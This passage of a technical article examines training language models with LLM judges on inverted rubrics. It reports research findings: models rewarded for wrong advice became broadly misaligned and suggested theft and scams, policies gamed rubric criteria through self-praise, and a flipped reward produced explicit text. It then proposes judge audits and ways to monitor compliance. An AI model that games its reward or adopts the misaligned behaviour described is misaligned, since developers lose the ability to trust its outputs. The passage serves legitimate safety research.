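Wang and colleagues then asked the trained models 44 open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o flagged answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Both versions of o3-mini had scored 0% before training, and the models rewarded for accuracy never became misaligned. Many of the models rewarded for errors did, and more so as training went on. The effect was stronger in the helpful-only version. For example, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the helpful-only model suggested options such as freelancing and selling unwanted belongings before it was trained on insecure code, and theft and online scams afterwards.

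The models rewarded for errors also became less coherent later in training. Wang and colleagues therefore reported results from the last checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of answers were garbled or off-topic and fewer than 15% were garbled, off-topic, absurd or refusals.

### What the results say about the judge

If o1 had reverted completely to ordinary standards, both sets of instructions would have trained the policies to give accurate answers, so neither set of models should have become misaligned. The difference between the two sets of models is good evidence that o1 followed the inverted instructions at least part of the time. It also counts against a simple prediction that models trained on inverted rewards drift back to conventional answers. This evidence doesn't depend on o1's grading, since GPT-4o scored the misalignment and the researchers read a sample of the worst answers from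 each misaligned model.

The rewards are much weaker evidence. A saturated reward shows only that the policy found answers the judge scores highly. The reward would also have saturated if the judge had reverted completely, probably very early, because o3-mini mostly gives accurate advice before training.

The height of the ceiling would be more informative. For a fully inverted rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest score available in the mixture model is the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so a judge with a λ of 0.4 could never give more than 0.6. A reward close to 1 would therefore mean that λ was close to 0 or 1, and the misalignment makes a λ close to 1 very unlikely.

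Even that would show only how the judge graded the answers that the policy ended up writing. A judge could reject most kinds of error, give full marks to one kind, and still produce a saturated reward. Perhaps o1 missed subtle mistakes and rewarded only absurd ones. Wang and colleagues were not testing the judge's fidelity, and they report misalignment rather than the share of answers that a doctor or mechanic would call wrong.

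Misalignment is a rough guide to the share of a model's answers that are wrong. In a related experiment, GPT-4o was trained to imitate mixtures of right and wrong answers. It became misaligned when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code, 75% had to be wrong. If reinforcement learning works similarly, a health model could become misaligned while still giving a lot of accurate advice, and a code model could write many vulnerabilities without becoming misaligned.

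The model may have lost coherence even though the judge applied its rubric faithfully. Garbled advice about an alternator isn't accurate, so a judge told to reward inaccuracy might reasonably score it well. The history teacher's rubric guards against this by also requiring fluent prose. Long training can also damage coherence, whatever the reward.

Some of the models seem to have earned their reward by taking on a character. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned other personas in their reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy", on many more prompts than models rewarded for accurate advice. This could be a problem for the teacher, who wants false dates but not a generally unpleasant model. But her prompts would ask for the errors openly, and these runs don't show whether that makes a difference.

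### The run that failed

The exception was the ordinary o3-mini trained to give wrong health advice. According to Wang and colleagues, this run collapsed and never achieved a high reward, and the model showed no misalignment.

The helpful-only model reached a ceiling on health advice, apparently with o1 as the judge, so o1 must have given high scores to at least some of the answers in that run. This weakens one possible explanation, that safety training had made o1 unwilling to reward dangerous medical errors.

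It seems more likely that the ordinary o3-mini wrote too little bad health advice for the judge to reward. Its scores on Inverse IFEval show that it is very good at getting questions wrong on request, but these prompts didn't request errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, than in imitation. In their imitation experiments with GPT-4o, safety training made no meaningful difference.

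A shortage of bad answers may not be the whole explanation. A policy that receives no useful signal should stay roughly as it was, but "collapsed" suggests something worse. Researchers could test this explanation by adding some of the helpful-only model's wrong answers to the ordinary model's training groups. If the ordinary model then learned, the judge was not the obstacle.

### GPT-3 as a judge of negotiators

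Training on a prompted model's verdicts predates these runs. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to reward agents for objectives that users had described or illustrated with examples. The agents were small neural networks that played games, not language models. A program turned the result of each game into text, GPT-3 assessed whether the result met the user's objective, and its answer became a reward of 1 or 0.

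The agents played three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. The matrix games were standard two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent had to pick an outcome with a particular property. In DealOrNoDeal, an agent called Alice negotiates with a partner called Bob over books, hats and balls.

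For the main experiments, Kwon and colleagues wrote the true objectives in code, so they could check both GPT-3's verdicts and the trained agents.

| Game | GPT-3's verdicts correct | Agents trained on GPT-3's verdicts | Agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 90% | 80% | 84% |

The agents did better than the judge in the matrix games because several outcomes can meet an objective, and an agent only has to learn one of them.

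The matrix-game objectives, such as maximizing the players' total reward, were standard ideas that GPT-3 had probably seen often. Two of the Ultimatum Game objectives were stranger. One user rejected any offer below 60% of the money, including an even split. Another accepted only an exact half and rejected even larger offers. GPT-3 made no errors when judging by the second user's objective, but neither did a simple classifier trained on the same examples.

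The clearest inversion was the "push-over" style in DealOrNoDeal, where Alice had to finish with fewer points than Bob. Agents trained for this style on GPT-3's verdicts finished an average of 2.95 points behind Bob, out of a possible 10, while agents trained for the "competitive" style finished 2.92 ahead. The game's rules, not GPT-3, determine the points, so this is good evidence that a prompted judge can train a policy towards an inverted goal.

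However, GPT-3's task was much easier than grading an essay. It could recognise a push-over by comparing two scores, and it had three example negotiations with short explanations. The explanations were important. In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points when Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation from its single example. In tests of the "stubborn" style, where Alice repeats the same proposal, varying or removing the explanations reduced accuracy from 97% to 79%. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", reduced it only to 91%.

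The agents also differed from a language-model policy. A small network trained to negotiate may have to unlearn some bargaining habits, but it doesn't start with a strong tendency to write accurate, helpful essays.

Familiarity with the games still affected how well GPT-3 judged. Describing the objective raised its accuracy on the usual matrix games by 48 points over a prompt with no objective. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs so that they no longer matched the usual versions, the gain was 36 points. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen the well-known versions in training.

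### Similar accuracy, different agents

The negotiation results also show why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. For the "versatile" style, where Alice never repeats a proposal, a conventional classifier judged the negotiations about as accurately as GPT-3. But about 70% of the negotiations were not versatile, and the classifier answered "no" 96% of the time. Its answers therefore gave the agents very little to learn from, and they did much worse than agents trained on GPT-3's answers.

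Replacing GPT-3 with the much smaller GPT-2 had a similar result. The verdicts became about 15 points less accurate on average, but the trained agents became 49 points less accurate.

Kwon and colleagues also tested objectives defined by ten study participants. Each person chose a negotiating style and labelled three example negotiations as showing it or not. Four of them chose accommodating styles such as "polite" or "push-over". GPT-3 then trained one agent with these labels and another with every "yes" and "no" swapped. On average, participants rated the first agent's match to their chosen style at 3.72 out of 5 and the second's at 1.56.

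GPT-3 judged the agents during training, but people gave these ratings, so the ratings are an independent check that the labels influenced the agents. They are weaker evidence that GPT-3 followed the swapped labels exactly, because an agent that learned the opposite style would get a low rating, but an agent that learned no clear style might get one too.

### Training a model to write plainly

More recent runs use rubrics to train language models to write in a particular style. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a collection of over 10,000 rubrics and used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. They named the resulting model Rubicon-preview.

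One of the rubrics, "Plain Narrative", rewards simple, restrained storytelling with short sentences, concrete details and understated emotion, and it penalises clichés and overly polished prose. It explicitly puts an authentic style above literary polish, so a judge that simply favoured impressive writing would grade incorrectly.

The paper illustrates the style with an answer to the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original Qwen model replied that it had no such experiences and suggested some that the user might have had. The trained model told a story called "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", which includes a 34-word sentence and describes the narrator's body as "a symphony of ache" and the valley below as "a mosaic of emerald forests and glimmering lakes".

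Training evidently changed the model, but the story is hardly plain prose. It has the sensory details that the rubric calls for, but seems to do the opposite of what it rewards on sentence length, restraint and polish. Huang and colleagues nonetheless present the story as a success and describe the trained model's style as generally plain.

One possible explanation is that the judge rewarded lyrical writing despite the rubric, which would be default reversion. Or the judge may have scored this story badly, in which case the policy had not learned what the judge rewarded. Other rubrics in the collection, which rewarded creativity or emotional expression, may instead have outweighed this one. The paper doesn't give the story's score, and one selected example can't show how the model usually writes.

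The paper also lacks a good independent check on the style. Huang and colleagues mention using human feedback to score responses at scale but give no figures for it. They rely on case studies for style and on benchmarks for overall ability. The average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but a model could achieve that while its prose became more ornate. Average sentence length before and after training would have been better evidence of whether the model had learned to write plainly.

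### Side effects of rewarding style

Early in their experiments, Huang and colleagues found that the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, raising its score without improving its answers. They examined responses with suspiciously high rewards and wrote another rubric to catch the common tricks. It gives zero to any response that opens by praising the user's question or that describes itself as, for example, well structured and comprehensive.

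Like the teacher's essays with corrected errors, these tricks scored well but were not what the rubric's author wanted. Huang and colleagues report that the new rubric made longer training possible, but they could write it only after seeing what the policy had learned to do.

Their method of choosing training examples could also cause problems with an inverted rubric. They had the original model answer each prompt and kept only prompts with mid-range scores, which removes examples that are too easy or may be faulty. But a model that always writes accurate essays would score near the bottom on almost all of the teacher's prompts, so a fixed cut-off based on ordinary tasks would discard most of her data, even if the judge and the rubric were both sound.

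Rewarding style can also make a model worse at following exact instructions. When Huang and colleagues trained a model only on creative and empathetic tasks, its scores fell by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, two tests of strict constraints. Training only on instruction following instead lowered its score on a test of emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. They call this the *seesaw effect*. They reduced it by training on instructions first and creative tasks afterwards. The final model scored higher than the original on Collie but still 1.85 points lower on IFEval.

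*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested Rubicon-preview separately and also found it better than the original at open-ended writing but worse on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench. If training improves prose but makes exact counts less reliable, the teacher could get well-written essays with five errors, even from a policy trained by a faithful judge.

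*Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run with at least one measurement that needs no judge. The run used 402 prompts with detailed instructions, each with about seven yes/no criteria curated by experts. Responses improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. On 81 prompts set aside for validation, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. These gains are probably a little too high, because the final checkpoint was chosen using the same 81 prompts.

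The average response also became 33% shorter, falling from 1,097 tokens to 733. If the policy had drifted towards the default preference for length that Ghate and colleagues found, its responses should have become longer, so the drop is mild evidence against that kind of drift. It doesn't show that the policy followed each prompt's style instructions. Testing that would require comparing responses to prompts that asked for brevity with responses to prompts that asked for detail. If both became equally short, the policy may simply have learned to write less.

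## Testing and correcting a judge before training on it

The within-prompt signal should predict the direction of training, so it should reveal whether a judge grades backwards. Measuring it takes a few hundred essays and can be done before the expense of training a policy.

### A four-cell audit

The history teacher could audit her judge on the criterion "contains a factual error" like this:

1. Write out the ordinary and the unusual criterion, and ask two people who didn't write them to check the wording. For an exact reversal, they should try to think of an essay that meets both versions or neither. They should also grade a few essays by the unusual version, because if they disagree with each other, the judge's disagreement with them means little.
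2. For each prompt, prepare one essay that satisfies the unusual criterion and one that violates it. An easy way is to take an accurate essay by the policy, change three facts and leave everything else alone.
3. Have the judge grade both essays by both criteria, in four separate prompts.
4. Repeat all the gradings at the temperature planned for training.

Every judgment falls into one of four cells, depending on the essay and the criterion. Subtracting pass rates as before gives a within-prompt signal for each criterion. The pass rates in this table are invented.

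| Judge | Ordinary: accurate | Ordinary: errors | Unusual: accurate | Unusual: errors | Ordinary signal | Unusual signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows both criteria | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Reverts partly | 90% | 10% | 40% | 60% | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Reverts completely | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Can't find the errors | 80% | 75% | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | +0.05 |
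| Fails nearly everything under the unusual criterion | 90% | 10% | 1% | 2% | +0.80 | +0.01 |

The last two judges look similar under the unusual criterion but need different remedies. One needs better knowledge of history or a list of the true facts. The other can find errors well, so the teacher should look for a fault in the wording of the unusual criterion or in her explanation of what a pass means.

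For the judge that reverts partly, the two signals also give a rough measure of how much. If a judge reverts completely on a random share *q* of essays, then

unusual signal = (1 − 2*q*) × ordinary signal

and the figures in the table give a *q* of 0.375.

The number of prompts needed depends on the signal *S* and on the share *D* of prompts where the two essays get different verdicts under the unusual criterion:

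number of prompts ≈ 7.84 × (*D* − *S*²) ÷ *S*²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the signal with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the HealthBench pairs, Qwen's verdicts differed on 55.5% of prompts, so *D* is 0.555. At that *D*, detecting a signal of 0.2 takes about 100 prompts, and detecting a signal of 0.1 takes about 430. If the verdicts always differed, detecting a signal of 0.2 would take about 190.

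With 200 prompts and two passes, the audit needs 1,600 judgments, which are cheap, though checking the facts in 400 essays will probably cost more. Extra passes can't replace extra prompts because they measure only the judge's inconsistency, but this can be large. When *PReMISE* re-ran a DeepSeek-V3 judge on pairs of responses, the winner changed 13.9% of the time even with the most consistent of the rubric sources it compared.

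### Looking for the compromise

An audit with two essays per prompt can miss a compromise, such as the essay that corrects its own errors. *PReMISE* includes a search for such responses, in which one model takes a criterion and writes a response designed to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. The judge scores the response, and a separate model that is shown neither the trick nor the score decides whether a high-scoring response is genuine.

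Such exploits got high scores 46.4% of the time before the criteria were edited. The researchers then had a model edit them, for example by capping the score of certain responses or naming things not to reward. This lowered the rate to 36.0% and hardly changed the agreement between judges, so this kind of editing helps but doesn't make a rubric safe to train on. The teacher might add that an error doesn't count if the essay corrects it, then run the search again.

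She should avoid the other repair in *PReMISE*, which keeps a criterion only if the responses people preferred usually score higher on it. That filter raised the judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but it would probably delete "contains three factual errors" from her rubric. Any method that tunes a rubric or judge to match ordinary preferences has the same problem.

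If the audit finds a weak signal, the judge's prompt is the easiest thing to change. A fuller explanation of the scoring and some worked examples helped raise the Inverse IFEval judges to 98% accuracy. Averaging scores from both directions of a scale can reduce mistakes about numbering, but it does not correct a judge that penalizes errors the rubric rewards.

### Negating the score in code

When a rubric exactly reverses the ordinary one, the judge can grade accuracy by the ordinary rubric without seeing the reversed one, and a program can subtract the score from six. An accurate essay that earns a 5 gives the policy a reward of 1. Reversion does no harm here because the rubric the judge uses matches its default standard. In the mixture model, the judge reports *d* whatever λ is, and −*d* is exactly *r*.

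Negating the ordinary criterion requires no extra grading. Every response that fails the ordinary criterion passes the negated one, so no response fails both. This can be too generous. If the ordinary criterion is "gives the correct drug dose", the negated one rewards a wrong dose, a missing dose and a page of random letters equally.

It also fails for the teacher's actual rubric, because an essay with nine errors would outscore one with three. She could negate the accuracy score alone and add an ordinary score for fluency, which would at least discourage nonsense. But if errors lower the fluency score too, as they did in the tests of criterion bleed, that cancels some of the reward for errors. The judge's factual mistakes also carry over, so if it mistakes a true but surprising statement for an error, the policy is rewarded for making that statement.

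*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run in which a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers were using human raters' choices to train a language model to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. They had told the raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model quickly learned to write only such text, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

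This model stayed fluent, although a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and that training still kept the model close to natural language. Presumably the penalty's sign changed twice, since changing it once would have rewarded the model for drifting from natural language. In a run without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment produced strings like "easily easily easily".

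The raters in the flipped run applied ordinary standards, and the code inverted the reward. A policy can evidently follow a negated reward very well, but the developer has little control over which fault it learns to produce. Gloomy stories would also have been the opposite of happy ones, but the policy produced explicit text because the raters' instructions singled it out. If the teacher negated a general score for history essays, she might get abuse or plagiarism instead of wrong dates.

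### Training a judge to depend on its rubric

Another option is to train the judge itself on pairs of essays, with each pair appearing twice, once with a rubric that favours the accurate essay and once with a rubric that favours the one with errors. A judge that ignores the rubric can then be right only half the time, so it has to use the rubric to do better.

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea. They trained a reward model that reads a list of principles along with the response. They began with ten principles, such as being concise or ethical, and wrote a negative version of each. A language model scored pairs of responses on each principle. For each training example, they picked some principles at random, negated some of those, and chose the winner using the principle with the largest score gap between the two responses.

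In their worked example, response A scores 2 for concision, 3 for ethics and 6 for being specific, while B scores 1, 5 and 5. With the ordinary principles, B wins because its two-point lead on ethics is the largest gap. If the ethics principle is negated, that gap counts for A, and A wins. The reward model therefore learns to prefer the less ethical response when the ethics principle is negated.

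However, some of the negative versions are not true opposites. The negative of "concise" requires a response that avoids directly addressing the task, so a long but direct answer meets neither version. Under the negated ethics principle, the AI should "avoid producing content that is free from" harmful material, which is the kind of double negative that judges misread in the counselling tests.

Sun and colleagues tested the reward model on human preference data with different principles in the prompt. With principles about helpfulness, its preferences matched people's on 72.1% of pairs about helpfulness and 64.1% of pairs about harmlessness. With principles about safety, the figures were 59.2% for helpfulness and 71.2% for harmlessness. They also added a sentence of self-praise to responses to try to mislead the model. Its accuracy was 17.3% with the helpfulness principles and 89.8% with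 principles against the AI commenting on its own response.

The text of the principles clearly affected the scores, but all of these tests rewarded things most people want. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model on inverted principles but did not report how well it followed them. They say the negative principles taught it to understand prohibitions, but they did not compare it with a model trained without those principles.

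#### RewardAnything

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested more principles and trained the judge differently. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and keeping 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Several models wrote responses meant to follow each principle, and four large models scored and ranked the responses. A program then looked for the longest ranking that enough of the four models supported, such as three. This produced about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

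Yu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO, starting from Qwen3-8B. It reads all the responses to a prompt together, writes out its reasoning, then scores each from 1 to 5 and ranks them. Most of its reward came from matching the reference scores and ranking, with larger penalties for misordering responses far apart in quality. The rest came from using the right format.

RABench contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both considered valid.

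| Judge | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything trained by imitation instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

Training brought RewardAnything, a small model, almost to the level of GPT-4.1. The comparison should have favoured GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 over RewardAnything, since both helped produce the reference rankings.

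The most informative version is the one Yu and colleagues trained and tested without principles. It still got about two pairs in three right, so general quality explains a good part of the benchmark score. The full model scored 14.5 points higher, which is good evidence that it uses the principle. On PrincipleBench, the gap between models with and without the principle was much smaller, but RewardAnything did poorly there, so its skill may not carry over well to other tests.

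One experiment by Yu and colleagues came close to testing a rubric that opposes ordinary taste. The judge compared correct, concise answers with wrong, detailed ones. When the principle put accuracy first, the judge chose the correct answer about 82% of the time. Under another principle, the judge had to favor only long responses and ignore accuracy completely, so a faithful judge should choose the wrong answer nearly every time. Yu and colleagues plot this result but don't discuss it. This principle still differs from the teacher's rubric, which rewards errors rather than ignoring them.

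The judge's standing instructions could also conflict with an inverted rubric. They put the principle above general preferences, but define a 5 as perfect adherence plus "excellent quality" and forbid endorsing harmful content. In an example from the paper, the principle calls for gentle teasing, and a user asks how to steal a PlayStation. The judge gave a score of 2 to a playful response that explained how to steal one and a 1 to a humourless refusal, but ranked the refusal higher. A policy trained on the scores would learn the opposite preference from one trained on the ranking.

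Training RewardAnything took 24 high-end GPUs, and four large models graded every set of responses to produce the labels. Using it takes less compute, because it can grade ten responses in one call instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. For an unusual rubric, a developer would also need to add some inverted principles to the training data and reserve others for testing.

#### Training that changes too much

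A judge trained only on inverted examples may learn to invert everything. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain, and the model's preferences also inverted in seven others. A teacher who trained a reward model to prefer false history might find it also preferred false medicine. Mixing in ordinary rubrics and pairing each inverted example with its ordinary version should reduce this risk, but the audit would have to cover other subjects to confirm that it did.

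Smaller corrections may be safer, but they achieve less. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tuned reward models on pairs of responses that isolated a single feature, such as length. This reduced average miscalibration, a measure of disagreement with people on such pairs, by only 6.9%. The fine-tuning targeted ordinary human preference, so correcting a judge for an unusual rubric would require labels based on that rubric.

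### Letting a program do the grading

Some unusual criteria don't need a judge. A program can check whether code has comments, whether advice contains bullet points, or whether an answer has exactly 23 words. Such a check has no default standard to fall back on. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. Sun and colleagues added a bonus for replying in the user's language, which software detected, and another for length. The length bonus was

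coefficient × response length ÷ 1,024

with a coefficient of 5 for general questions and −2 for reasoning questions. A 512-token response therefore gained 2.5 points on a general question and lost 1 on a reasoning question. Reversing a preference for length is just a change of sign.

Planted errors are harder to count, but the teacher can choose them in advance. She could give the policy a list of three false facts to include, such as 1798 for the fall of the Bastille, and have a program search each essay for them. The program could also reject any essay that contains "1789", which would catch most corrections. But it would wrongly reject an essay that mentions another event from that year, and it would miss an essay that spells out the true date in words or adds an error that isn't on the list.

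If the policy must invent its own errors, a judge can find them and a program can do the rest. The judge marks each statement true or false, without being told that anyone wants errors. For a count of *k* errors, the program then gives a score of

5 − (4/3) × |*k* − 3|

or 1 if that is higher. This gives a 5 for three errors and a 1 for none, as the teacher's rubric requires. It separates recognising an error from approving of it, so a judge with a strong preference for accuracy could still be useful.

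The count has to be accurate, though. If the judge misses one error in five at random and never invents any, an essay with three errors scores 4.20 on average and one with four scores 4.17, so training would hardly discourage the fourth error. Giving the judge a list of the facts would help, but someone would have to prepare one for every topic.

### Measuring compliance during training

The judge's signal can change as the policy changes, so the developer also needs a measure of rubric compliance that doesn't come from the judge. At regular intervals, the developer should have the policy write essays for prompts outside the training set and have a person or a program count how many meet the rubric. If this measure also feeds into the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it, and it is no longer an independent check.

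The count should separate the kinds of essay, because an overall figure can hide a drift towards corrected errors. Reading 50 essays gives a share accurate to within about 14 percentage points, and reading 200 gives one accurate to within about 7. Using a second language model would be cheaper, but it may have the same default standard as the first. *PReMISE* found that agreement between judges doesn't mean a rubric is hard to exploit.

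Human readers can miss things too. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise, and raters preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But a simple count showed that the models were mostly copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Nobody had told the raters to penalise copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters were mainly checking for copying because it was quick. The teacher's readers could likewise start approving any essay with an obvious wrong date, so she should occasionally slip in essays with a known number of errors.

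Someone also has to act on the results. After their overnight accident, Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater halt a bad run, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord. A program could also stop a run whenever the reward rises while compliance falls. The teacher would have to set the threshold loosely enough to allow for sampling error, and some runs would still stop unnecessarily.
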